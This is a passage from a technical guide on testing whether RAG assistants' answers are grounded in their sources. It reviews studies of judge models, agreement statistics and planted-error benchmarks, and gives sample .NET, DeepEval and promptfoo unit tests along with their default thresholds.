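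Claim extractors probably merge facts more often than they invent claims, at least with small models. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) used a small model to extract claims from biomedical answers. Of the 50 sets of claims the researchers checked, eight contained merged facts, 12 contained needlessly split facts and three contained invented claims. Invented claims do less harm to a groundedness test than merged ones because the judge can reject them as unsupported, which can cause a false alarm but can't hide an error.

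An evaluator that checks whole sentences gives one verdict on all the claims in each sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split more than 10,000 sentences from summaries into separate claims and found about five per sentence, so each verdict covers about five claims, any of which could be wrong.

Splitting more finely reduces this risk, but it requires more verdicts from the evaluator and changes the average. If the splitter divides the supported part of C into six claims instead of three, C's score rises from 0.75 to 6/7, or about 0.86, and the fabricated claim becomes easier to miss.

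The benefit of splitting a claim into pieces also depends on the evidence for each piece. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved fact-checking when each piece had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. With broader evidence or noisy verdicts, splitting could make no difference or do harm.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of splitting answers to questions into claims. Working sentence by sentence gave a recall of 0.892 and a precision of 0.735, while extracting all the claims at once gave a recall of 0.830 and a precision of 0.755. The gain in recall is probably worth the small loss in precision for a test meant to catch fabrications. It also makes sense to read the extracted claims for a few dozen answers before trusting the scores, since a person can easily spot a missing or merged claim.

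### Long contexts lower detection

The shop's policy is one sentence, but full terms and conditions can run to thousands of words. They may well mention free postage, perhaps for large orders, and a judge could mistake that for evidence of free returns.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of length in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, using a benchmark called TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers by three language models to questions with reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. Human annotators labelled each sentence of the answers, and the researchers compared several detectors. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, for finding faulty answers.

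| Length of context | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| Over 5,000 characters | 0.621 | 0.504 |

The judge scored as well on medium-length contexts as on short ones, and its score fell only when contexts exceeded 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words of English. The fine-tuned detector's score fell about twice as much.

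Length may not explain the whole drop. TRIVIA+ draws on several older question sets, so its long contexts may also come with different kinds of questions. The labels are also imperfect. After training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each answer received several votes. The drop from length is probably smaller with a current judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer than 4% of absent claims in PARCEL with whole court decisions as the context.

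One remedy is to check each claim against smaller pieces of the context. Yu and colleagues use overlapping windows of 25 sentences, then check the claim against the full text. The second check is necessary because the evidence may be spread across windows. In their example, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. To see that the context supports this, the judge must combine three sentences that do not all appear in any single window. Removing the second check lowered recall from 0.718 to 0.655 on the smaller test set.

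Shorter windows caused more false alarms. Precision on the larger set was 0.679 with 15-sentence windows overlapping by five sentences, compared with 0.772 with 25-sentence windows overlapping by ten.

The method also requires many verdicts per answer. With 20 claims and a context of four windows, it needs 80 verdicts on the windows and 20 on the full text. The complete procedure cost about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini as the judge, so a test suite of 1,000 answers would cost about $10 per run, and more with a stronger judge.

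### When the context is wrong

A grounded answer can be false because the policy page is outdated or because the page itself contains a fabrication. Suppose an employee has a language model draft the shop's new returns page, and nobody notices that the model invented free return postage. If the assistant retrieves that page and gives answer C, C scores 1 under Ragas' rule.

A better judge can't catch errors that come from incorrect passages, because it is correct that the answer matches the passage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator can miss these errors, and that it can flag true statements when the context is incomplete. Chen and colleagues also assume that the context is accurate. The detection rates in both studies therefore leave out these errors, and a live system will probably produce more false answers than one would expect from those rates.

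A judge that relies on its own knowledge might occasionally catch an absurd error in the context, but not a believable one, such as a false claim of free postage. Restricting the judge to the text removes even the chance of catching the absurd error.

The remedy is to check the source separately. Someone who knows the shop's actual policy can review the page or write reference answers for the most important questions. A reference answer exposes the error even if the page supports it, as long as someone updates the reference answer when the policy changes.

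### How well the metrics detect fabrications

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three ready-made tools on questions about companies' financial reports: Ragas' faithfulness metric, the groundedness metric from TruLens (another evaluation library), and RefChecker, which extracts claims and compares them with a source. All three used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a short yes-or-no prompt asking whether the source supported each answer.

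One set of answers came from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, and the other from the more capable GPT-4.1 mini.

| Detector | Qwen answers: precision | Qwen answers: recall | GPT-4.1 mini answers: precision | GPT-4.1 mini answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 68% | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| TruLens | 90% | 54% | 49% | 96% |
| RefChecker | 85% | 69% | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, yes or no | 76% | 86% | 94% | 40% |
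| GPT-5, yes or no | 77% | 93% | 92% | 66% |

Ragas was the steadiest of the three tools, but on GPT-4.1 mini's answers it missed almost a quarter of the faulty ones, and a quarter of the answers it flagged were not faulty. TruLens missed nearly half of the faulty answers in the first set. In the second set, it caught almost all of the faulty answers, but half of those it flagged were not faulty. This reversal may come from the threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize F1.

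Tan and colleagues counted an answer as flagged only if RefChecker found a contradicted claim in it, a rule similar to DeepEval's default. RefChecker's recall was 12%, and it missed most of the faulty answers by GPT-4.1 mini because the rule didn't require claims to be supported.

The direct yes-or-no judges also found a smaller share of the errors when the better writer, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the answers. GPT-4.1's recall fell from 86% to 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 73% to 18%. The researchers suggest that small inaccuracies are harder to notice in GPT-4.1 mini's answers because they are fluent and sound reasonable. If so, a developer who switches to a better assistant may get fewer errors but miss a larger share of them.

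These results depend on labels from an automatic detector and two judge models. The researchers discarded answers if neither judge agreed with the detector, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 also makes Ragas and TruLens look better than they would in practice, because a developer can't find that threshold without a set of labelled answers.

Results with human labels are less encouraging. Tamber and colleagues ran the Ragas prompt with six judge models on four sets of summaries that people had checked. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of good summaries passed. Guessing scores 50%. The judges' averages across the four sets ranged from 65.4% to 73.0%, with GPT-4o scoring highest. On FaithBench, a set of summaries of articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed, the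 best judge reached only 67.4%.

HHEM-2.1-Open, the small classifier that Ragas can use in place of a judge model, averaged 67.1% when it checked claims one by one. When Yu and colleagues gave Vectara's version whole answers, it did much worse at catching errors. At the recommended threshold, it raised no false alarms on the 408 answers but caught 27% of the faulty ones. On the larger set, it caught 61%. The researchers used a language model to help choose which labels in that set to recheck, which may favour evaluators that use language models.

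Natural errors are also harder to find than errors inserted on purpose. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on a benchmark of deliberately false answers but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally. PARCEL's false claims are also deliberate, so judges may accept a larger share of the fabrications that occur in ordinary use than of those in PARCEL.

FaithJudge achieved the best result on FaithBench. It shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people. With o3-mini as the judge, its balanced accuracy was 84.0%. Majority votes across several models reached at most 80.7%, and Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge, partly to save computing costs. The method also requires people to mark errors in several summaries of every article. Even with these examples, FaithJudge passed 74 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted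 errors and failed 27 of the 203 good ones.

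## How evaluators are checked against people and planted errors

Researchers check an evaluator in two main ways. They have people rate a sample of answers and compare the ratings with the evaluator's scores, or they plant known errors in good answers and count how many the evaluator catches. Human ratings cover the errors an assistant actually makes, but a sample of a hundred answers may contain very few serious ones. Researchers can plant as many serious errors as they like, and they know in advance which answers are wrong, but planted errors may not resemble the ones the assistant makes on its own.

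### Measuring agreement

Most comparisons with people report a correlation, which measures whether the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the human ratings. The most common version is Pearson's:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the human rating of an answer, y is the evaluator's score for it, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all answers. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the answers' ranks instead of their scores.

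An evaluator can have a serious weakness even when its scores correlate highly with people's ratings. Suppose a relevance evaluator scores 100 answers from the shop's assistant, and people rate the same answers for overall quality.

| Type of answer | Number | Human rating | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct but incomplete | 32 | 3 | 3 |
| Off topic | 32 | 1 | 1 |
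| Wrong deadline, like B | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The correlation is high, at 0.89, but the evaluator gives full marks to all four answers that would mislead a customer about the deadline.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the simplest measure is the share of answers on which the evaluator and the people agree. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

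The observed agreement is pₒ, and the chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the two would agree if each kept its totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. With a pass mark of 3, the people pass 64 answers, the evaluator passes 68, and they agree on 96. Chance agreement is 0.64 × 0.68 + 0.36 × 0.32 = 0.55, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.91, which doesn't reveal the problem either.

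Suppose the developer repairs the search step and the off-topic answers disappear. Of the remaining 68 answers, people pass 64 and the evaluator passes all of them. They still agree on 94% of the answers, but chance agreement is now also 94%, so kappa is 0. The unchanged evaluator misses the same four errors, but its kappa has fallen from 0.91 to 0 because the easy failures are gone.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement:

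pₑ = 2 × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two pass rates. For the 68 answers, π is 0.97, chance agreement is 0.06 and AC1 is 0.94. People argue for AC1 because kappa can be close to zero even when two raters agree on nearly every item. But in this example, an evaluator that passes every answer still gets an AC1 of 0.94.

Two other measures keep missed errors and false alarms apart:

detection rate = faulty answers the evaluator fails ÷ all faulty answers

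false alarm rate = good answers the evaluator fails ÷ all good answers

The detection rate (another name for recall) is 32 ÷ 36, or 89%, for the original 100 answers, and the false alarm rate is 0. The developer has to split the detection rate by type of error to find that it is 100% for off-topic answers and 0% for wrong deadlines, because the overall figures look excellent here too.

### What people are asked to rate

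Comparing an evaluator with human ratings is informative only if people rate the quality that the evaluator measures. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested evaluators from four libraries. Employees of the French telecoms company Orange wrote 96 questions in French about its business documents, and a RAG system built on GPT-3.5 answered them. Two raters gave each answer a single score from 1 to 5 for factuality and relevance combined. Their scores correlated at 0.85, a rough ceiling for how well an automatic metric could correlate with human ratings.

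The four metrics for faithfulness or hallucination, which measure groundedness, correlated only weakly with the human scores. This is weak evidence of how well they measure groundedness, because the raters would give an off-topic answer like D a 1 even if it were perfectly grounded in the page the system fetched. The metrics also had no access to the reference answers. The result does show that a groundedness score is a poor substitute for an overall quality score. Metrics from RAGChecker, a library that compares claims with a reference answer, did best, and METEOR, an older word-overlap score, did surprisingly well. The sample was small, so the confidence intervals are wide.

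RAGChecker's claim recall is meant to assess the retrieved passages, but its correlation of nearly 0.7 with the human ratings of the answers looks suspiciously high. A direct measure of how much of the necessary text the system had retrieved had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly reflects the difficulty of the question.

For example, a metric that measures only a question's difficulty, without using the answer, would correlate with the human ratings because easy questions tend to get better answers. But it would be useless for comparing two assistants, since both would get the same scores on the same questions.

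The remedy is to have at least two assistants answer the same questions and to calculate the correlation separately for each question, so that every answer in a comparison faces the same difficulty. This is why answers A and B are a fair test, since any difference between their scores must come from the answers. Brabant had only one system, so the study's high correlations might come from the questions. Its low correlations are more informative, because a metric that correlates poorly with a criterion can't be a good measure of it.

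### When almost every answer is good

Two studies from 2026 report good agreement between people and Ragas-style groundedness scores. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) used Ragas to compare hundreds of RAG configurations and states that a check by two annotators validated the scores. The other study, *ragR*, describes the agreement in enough detail for readers to interpret it.

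The *ragR* researchers rebuilt Ragas' metrics in R, a programming language for statistics. GPT-4o mini answered 30 questions about each of three texts, then split its answers into statements and checked each statement against the retrieved passages. Two annotators independently checked the same statements. The agreement and AC1 columns compare the evaluator with the annotators.

| Text | Statements | Agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Kappa between annotators |
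|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 90.1% | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Policy brief on social media | 175 | 93.1% | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 77 | 90.3% | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The researchers describe the agreement on groundedness as very strong. It is by raw agreement or AC1, but kappa for the policy brief is slightly below zero. The reported coefficients imply that the annotators marked about 6% of the brief's statements as unsupported. An evaluator that passed every statement would therefore have agreed with them about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the real evaluator did.

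The annotators agreed with each other far better than with the evaluator on the same statements, so vague instructions don't explain the low kappas. The researchers note that the evaluator and the annotators seldom picked the same statements as unsupported. This may not matter much for judging whether an assistant is grounded on average, but a unit test is meant to catch the few unsupported statements, and the evaluator did badly on those.

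The comparison also can't detect claims that GPT-4o mini failed to extract, because the annotators judged only the statements it had extracted. If it dropped "Return postage is free" from answer C, neither the evaluator nor the annotators would have assessed that claim.

The same problem affects scores on a five-point scale. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied a RAG system for the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 of its answers, as did the judge model, Qwen3 32B. For groundedness, the human average was 4.78 out of 5 and the judge's was 4.82.

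The judge was off by 0.18 points on average, only slightly better than an evaluator that gave every answer a 5, which would have been off by 0.22. On relevance, where the human average was 4.18, the judge was off by 0.17 points, much better than the 0.82 from always giving a 5.

The annotators' groundedness ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01, about what chance would produce. This means that they disagreed about which answers were exceptions to the usual rating, or that they used the scale differently. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low value to the lack of variation in the ratings, and argue that even perfectly consistent annotators would score near zero if almost every answer got the same rating. But alpha would have been 1 if all three annotators had given a 3 to the same five answers and a 5 to the rest.

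The second explanation may be part of it, because the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the annotators' average, which pure noise would be very unlikely to produce.

A better sample can avoid much of this trouble. In *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked 90 claims against the web pages cited for them. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims that matched, partly matched and didn't match the page. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, averaged 0.71 between the judge (GPT-5.4) and the annotators and 0.81 between the annotators. These figures are more reassuring than 93% agreement on a set with hardly any errors. They don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers set the proportions.

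### Comparisons that expose a broken evaluator

Checking an evaluator against people can also reveal a programming mistake. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) compared two ways of answering questions about 24 research papers and built an automatic scorer to check whether the cited sources supported each claim. Two annotators then labelled 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94, but the scorer agreed with them on only 50 to 54.

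The cause was partly a bug that cut off one system's evidence after 1,500 characters, so the scorer never received some of the supporting text. After the repair, agreement rose to between 65 and 69 claims. This is still poor, because the annotators judged about four-fifths of the cited claims to be supported, and passing every claim would probably have matched their labels more often.

Using a second judge model instead of people is cheaper but shows only whether the models agree. Cochran had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same answers from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 on how well an answer connected findings from different papers, a criterion defined by things that can be counted, but only 0.04 on groundedness. Gemini gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while GPT-5.4 used more of the scale.

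The exact figures could easily change because there were only 13 questions, but the same two models agreed closely on one criterion and hardly at all on another. This suggests that a criterion's definition matters as well as the model. Using Gemini as the only judge would have reversed one of the study's main findings, that the ordinary RAG system was competitive on groundedness for single-fact questions.

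### Unit tests for evaluators

Planting errors supplies bad answers when real ones are scarce. *GroUSE* (Muller and colleagues, 2024) contains 144 tests, built from nine questions with 16 variations each of the answer and sources. Some variations contain a fault, such as a missing detail or a wrong citation. Others are good answers that an evaluator might wrongly penalize. In one type, the sources contain an absurd claim and the answer repeats it faithfully, so a judge that relies on its training instead of the sources will wrongly mark the answer as faulty.

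To test Ragas and DeepEval, Muller and colleagues had three annotators estimate the proportion of relevant and faithful facts in each answer. An evaluator passed a test if its score was within 0.2 of the annotators' average. Both libraries used GPT-4 as the judge, and both failed many of the tests. For example, the annotators considered every claim in an answer about Pluto and Neptune faithful, but Ragas scored its faithfulness at 0.75.

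The two libraries' faithfulness results also differed considerably, although Muller and colleagues considered the definitions similar. They attributed the difference to the wording of the prompts. The scoring rules may also have contributed, since DeepEval's current default passes claims that the sources don't address, but Ragas' rule doesn't.

The tolerance of 0.2 makes the test stricter for short answers. If an evaluator misses the free postage in C, it gives a score of 1.00 instead of 0.75 and fails. With ten claims in the answer, the same mistake would raise the score from 0.90 to 1.00, and the evaluator would pass.

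Muller and colleagues also wrote their own prompts and tried them with several judge models. The table shows the share of tests passed, averaged over six criteria, and the share for faithfulness alone.

| Judge | All criteria | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.7% | 72.2% |
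| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 55.0% | 72.2% |

These models are old. The researchers also tuned the prompts for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-4o, which favoured GPT-4. The judges saw a correct answer next to the one they were scoring, but a groundedness evaluator normally doesn't see one. Without the correct answer in the prompt, GPT-4's overall result fell from 92.6% to 71.8%, but its faithfulness result fell only from 93.8% to 91.0%.

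*GroUSE* compared Mixtral 8x7B with Prometheus 2 8x7B, a version of Mixtral trained specifically for evaluation. On completeness, Prometheus's scores correlated better with GPT-4's than Mixtral's did (0.62 against 0.43), but Prometheus passed only 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%. A judge can rank answers in roughly the right order and still give the wrong score to a clearly good or clearly bad one. Part of the gap may come from the format, because some tests require the judge to return no score and Prometheus had learned always to give one from 1 to 5.

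*GroUSE* has few tests for fabrication. Two of its three types of faithfulness fault are wrong or missing citations, and only the third, with one test per question, distorts what the sources say. No type specifically covers plausible additions such as free postage. A judge could therefore do well on *GroUSE* and still pass answer C.

### Planted errors in current systems

*EverydayBench* is a more recent test with stronger models. It evaluates AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, on everyday jobs such as comparing products or planning a trip using information from the web. Huang and colleagues planted 472 errors in the agents' work and compared three ways of judging it.

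The simplest judge received the task and the result and gave one overall score. The second used a rubric written for the task. The full method also fetched the cited pages and checked the claims against them before applying the rubric.

| Planted error | Number | One prompt | Rubric only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation swapped for a page on another site | 116 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
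| Citation swapped for another page on the same site | 117 | 77.8% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Changed value, such as a price | 120 | 74.2% | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| Altered name | 119 | 73.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| All | 472 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 90.7% |

In total, the one-prompt judge caught 381 errors, the rubric-only judge 392 and the full method 428. All three caught nearly every citation to an unrelated site, but they differed on subtle errors. The full method missed changed values most often, in about one case in seven. A changed value is also the closest match to B's wrong deadline.

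The full method also flagged 14 of 120 claims that the researchers had left unmodified, a false alarm rate of 11.7%. With only 120 such claims, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 19%. At 11.7%, if the errors are independent, a fully supported answer with four claims has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.883⁴).

Huang and colleagues didn't run the other two judges on the controls, so the comparison is incomplete. A judge that flagged everything would have caught all 472 errors. The one-prompt judge could be the better choice for some tests if it raises far fewer false alarms than the full method, but it could also catch fewer errors and raise more false alarms.

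The planted errors also leave out a type that agents commonly produce. When Huang and colleagues analysed why real work from four of the strongest configurations lost points, the most frequent fault in the research was a claim that went beyond its cited page. For example, when a bookstore asked for ways to grow its newsletter, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed referral rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the cited page supported only the public mention. C's free postage is the same kind of error. None of the four planted types adds a plausible detail to a supported claim, so the 90.7% is weak evidence of how often the method would catch one.

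A developer can plant errors without a benchmark. For the shop, the developer could take correct answers and change the deadline in some, remove the mention of the receipt from others and add a benefit such as free postage to the rest. The developer also needs an unaltered copy of each answer to measure false alarms. The detection rate for each type of error then shows which errors the evaluator misses.

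Another useful planted error is a wrong context. If the evaluator receives answer A with the shop's opening hours as the context, its groundedness score should drop sharply. DeepEval's default rule would still give A a full score, because the opening hours contradict nothing in it. Bal and Puhan got the same result by removing the context, and they recommend always reading DeepEval's faithfulness score together with its relevance score. Doing so would expose the missing context in their test but not the wrong context in this one, because A is relevant.

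### Long answers, familiar answers and shared errors

Research from 2023, which Cochran cites, found that judge models tend to favour longer answers and their own output. When a judge compares two answers, it may also favour one because of the order they appear in. The size of these effects in current judges is less certain.

Length can raise a score even if the judge is not biased toward longer answers. A claim-based evaluator gives B a score of 0.67 because two of its three claims are supported. Suppose the assistant adds, "Remember to bring the original receipt. You need the receipt for a refund. The refund covers the full price." If the evaluator counts each repetition as a new claim, B scores 5/6, or 0.83. It then passes a threshold of 0.7, although the customer has learned nothing new and the deadline is still wrong.

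Comparing a judge's average scores with people's may not reveal a preference for long answers. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge this risk and point out that their judge's average scores were at most 0.14 points above the human ones. But if a judge overrated long answers and underrated short ones by the same amount, the averages could still match. It would be better to compare the judge's scores with people's separately for short and long answers, or to have the judge score the same answer with and without padding.

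Evidence of self-preference is just as hard to interpret. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge its own answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two judges' scores differed by 0.25 to 0.56 on Haiku's answers and by 0.26 to 0.41 on Llama's. This is consistent with Haiku scoring its own answers leniently. But Mohammadi notes that Haiku and Llama write differently, and one style may be harder for Haiku to judge.

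Either way, the choice of judge mattered in practice. With Sonnet as the judge, the difference between the two models was −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.08, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Both judges come from Anthropic, so switching between them can't reveal a general preference for Anthropic's models.

Levy and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to write the answers and to judge them. When they switched the judge to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faithfulness scores changed, but the order of their four main configurations stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 220 of the examples, and its scores correlated with GPT-5.1's at only 0.44. Levy and colleagues conclude that the relative order is more trustworthy than the exact scores. This makes the scores more useful for choosing between two assistants than for a unit test, which compares an exact score with a fixed threshold.

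A judge may also repeat the mistakes of the model it is testing. If a model misreads "original receipt" as "any receipt" when it writes an answer, it may misread it again when it checks the answer. In *ragR*, GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers, and it rarely identified the unsupported statements that people found in them. Shared errors could explain this result, but so could a general weakness at spotting unsupported statements. Having a different model judge the same statements would help separate the two explanations.

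Planted errors are a poor test of whether a judge shares the tested model's misconceptions, because the model didn't make those errors. A second judge from another company can help, but it may share some of the same misconceptions. People therefore need to read some of the answers that every judge passed, since checking only the answers on which the judges disagree would leave out the errors that all of them missed.

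## Running evaluators inside unit-test frameworks

A unit test checks its result with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, such as `assert add(2, 2) == 4` in Python. A test framework finds the tests in a project, runs them and reports which ones failed. MSTest and xUnit do this for .NET, and pytest does it for Python.

Programmers often write a test in three steps, which *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls arrange, act and assert. The programmer prepares the inputs, runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. An evaluator adds a second model call between the last two steps. The assistant writes an answer, the judge model scores it, and the assertion checks the score.

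### The return-policy test in .NET

Before any test runs, the developer sets up the evaluators, the judge model and a folder for the results:

```csharp
static readonly ReportingConfiguration s_config =
    DiskBasedReportingConfiguration.Create(
        storageRootPath: "./eval-results",
        evaluators: [new RelevanceEvaluator(), new GroundednessEvaluator()],
        chatConfiguration: new ChatConfiguration(judgeClient),
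        enableResponseCaching: true);
```

The test below adapts a sample about the distances of planets from *Put your AI to the Test with Microsoft.Extensions.AI.Evaluation* (Microsoft, 2025). `ShopAssistant.AskAsync` stands in for the shop's own code.

```csharp
[TestMethod]
public async Task ReturnPolicyAnswerIsGrounded()
{
    await using ScenarioRun run =
        await s_config.CreateScenarioRunAsync("Shop.ReturnPolicy");

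    // Arrange
    var question = new ChatMessage(ChatRole.User, "What is the return policy?");
    var policy = new GroundednessEvaluatorContext(
        "Items can be returned within 30 days with the original receipt for a full refund.");

    // Act
    ChatResponse answer = await ShopAssistant.AskAsync(question);
    EvaluationResult result = await run.EvaluateAsync([question], answer, [policy]);

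    // Assert
    NumericMetric groundedness =
        result.Get<NumericMetric>(GroundednessEvaluator.GroundednessMetricName);
    Assert.IsFalse(groundedness.Interpretation!.Failed);
}
```

Suppose the assistant returns answer C, with the invented free postage. `EvaluateAsync` passes the question, the answer and the policy to both evaluators, and each evaluator sends its own prompt to the judge. The test then looks up the groundedness metric by name. The metric holds the score, any error messages (which the library calls diagnostics) and an interpretation with a rating and a pass-or-fail flag.

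The rules for interpreting scores are in *EvaluationMetricExtensions.cs*. A score of 5 is "Exceptional", 4 is "Good", 3 is "Average", 2 is "Poor" and 1 is "Unacceptable". Any score below 4 fails, including "Average". If the judge gives C a 3, the flag is true, the assertion is false and the test correctly fails. But the rubric that applies when the evaluator has the question also allows a 5, and with that score the test passes.

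When the function ends, the library writes the result to disk, even if the assertion failed. One command turns the folder into a web page:

```
dotnet aieval report -p <path to eval-results> -o report.html
```

The report lists every scenario with its scores and can show how the scores have changed over time. In xUnit the test is nearly the same, with `[Fact]` in place of `[TestMethod]` and `Assert.False` in place of `Assert.IsFalse`.

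Three choices in this code affect what the test can catch. First, only the metrics in the assertions can make the test fail. The relevance score appears in the report, but the test would pass even if that score were 1. Microsoft's sample has the same gap. Its second test supplies the correct distances to Mars and runs the groundedness evaluator, but asserts only that the answer is coherent, so an assistant that got the distance wrong could pass.

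The second choice is which model to use as the judge. In Microsoft's sample, the assistant and the evaluators share one connection, so the model grades its own answers. This is convenient for a demonstration, but the model may repeat its mistakes when judging.

The third is where the context comes from. The test above uses a fixed copy of the policy. If the search step fetches the opening hours by mistake and the assistant gives answer D, the groundedness test fails because D has nothing to do with the policy. D would look well grounded if the test used the text the assistant retrieved as the context. The fixed copy is therefore better for testing the whole assistant, provided someone updates it when the policy changes. The retrieved text is better for checking whether the model sticks to what it receives.

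### The same test in DeepEval and promptfoo

DeepEval works with pytest, which by default collects functions whose names begin with `test_`. The version below includes the setting that stops unaddressed claims from counting as faithful.

```python
from deepeval import assert_test
from deepeval.metrics import FaithfulnessMetric
from deepeval.test_case import LLMTestCase

def test_return_policy():
    question = "What is the return policy?"
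    answer, passages = ask_shop_assistant(question)
    case = LLMTestCase(input=question, actual_output=answer,
                       retrieval_context=passages)
    assert_test(case, [FaithfulnessMetric(threshold=0.9,

penalize_ambiguous_claims=True)])
```

The command `deepeval test run test_shop.py` runs it. `passages` is a list of the texts the assistant retrieved. C should score 0.75 and fail.

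Promptfoo needs no test function, because the developer describes the test in a configuration file:

```yaml
tests:
  - vars:
      context: Items can be returned within 30 days with the original receipt for a full refund.
      query: What is the return policy?
    assert:
      - type: context-faithfulness
        threshold: 0.9
```

The rest of the file names the prompt and the model to test. If the assistant returns its sources with its answer, the `contextTransform` setting can extract the context from that response.

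### Default thresholds

Both examples set a threshold of 0.9. If a developer omits the threshold, the library uses its default, and defaults vary widely. The .NET libraries use 4 out of 5. Microsoft's Foundry page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* gives 3 out of 5. DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics* gives 0.5 for every metric, and promptfoo uses 0 for faithfulness.

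The table applies these defaults to the groundedness scores that an error-free judge should give B and C. The .NET row assumes that the evaluator receives the question. The Foundry row assumes that it doesn't, as in Microsoft's sample configuration, and that Foundry's judge uses the same five levels as the .NET rubric.

| Tool | Default threshold | B (60 days) | C (free postage) |
|---|---|---|---|
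| .NET libraries | 4 of 5 | 3, fails | 3 to 5, fails or passes |
| Foundry | 3 of 5 | 2, fails | 3, passes |
| DeepEval | 0.5 of 1 | 0.67, passes | 1.00, passes |
| promptfoo | 0 of 1 | 0.67, passes | 0.75, passes |

No default threshold reliably stops C. DeepEval and promptfoo also pass B, even though their judges correctly identify the wrong deadline. Promptfoo even passes D, because an answer with no supported claims scores 0, which meets the default minimum of 0. This default therefore records a score without testing anything. Promptfoo's own examples set the minimum to 0.8 or 0.9.

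Raising the threshold makes C fail only if the scoring rule already penalizes it. In DeepEval, C gets a perfect score and passes at any threshold unless the developer turns on `penalize_ambiguous_claims`. Even then, C fails only if the threshold is above 0.75. The sample code in DeepEval's documentation of the metric uses 0.7, so C would still pass.

The word-overlap evaluators in the .NET libraries have their own default, under which an F1 score below 0.5 fails, as Microsoft notes in a comment in its sample code. With A as the reference answer, B passes with 0.93 and the correct paraphrase fails with 0.24.

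A developer can replace the library's interpretation of a score, as a sample in Microsoft's *Evaluation examples* does, but writing the pass mark into the assertion is simpler. A reader of `Assert.IsFalse(groundedness.Interpretation!.Failed)` can't tell that the pass mark is 4, and the test would become stricter or looser if a later version of the library changed that mark.

### Tests that pass with nothing measured

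In the .NET library, a test that checks only that a metric has not failed can pass without a score. The library marks a metric as failed only if it has a numeric score below 4. If the evaluator finds no readable score in the judge's reply, the library rates the metric "Inconclusive" but leaves `Failed` as false, so `Assert.IsFalse(groundedness.Interpretation!.Failed)` succeeds.

This could happen if the judge doesn't follow the required format or uses up its 800 tokens before it gives the score. The risk is probably higher with reasoning models, since some services count hidden reasoning towards the limit. A score above 5, which could occur if the judge scores out of ten, is also inconclusive and also passes. A score of 0 is inconclusive too, but it fails because it is below 4.

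If the developer forgets to pass the policy as context, Microsoft's groundedness evaluator adds an error to the diagnostics and returns early, without a score or an interpretation. Reading `Interpretation!.Failed` then throws an exception, because the exclamation mark only silences the compiler warning about a possible missing value. The test fails, as it should, but with an unhelpful message.

A developer who sees that exception may be tempted to "fix" it by making the code tolerate a missing interpretation:

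```csharp
Assert.IsFalse(groundedness.Interpretation?.Failed == true);
```

Now nothing throws, and the test passes every time, whatever the assistant writes.

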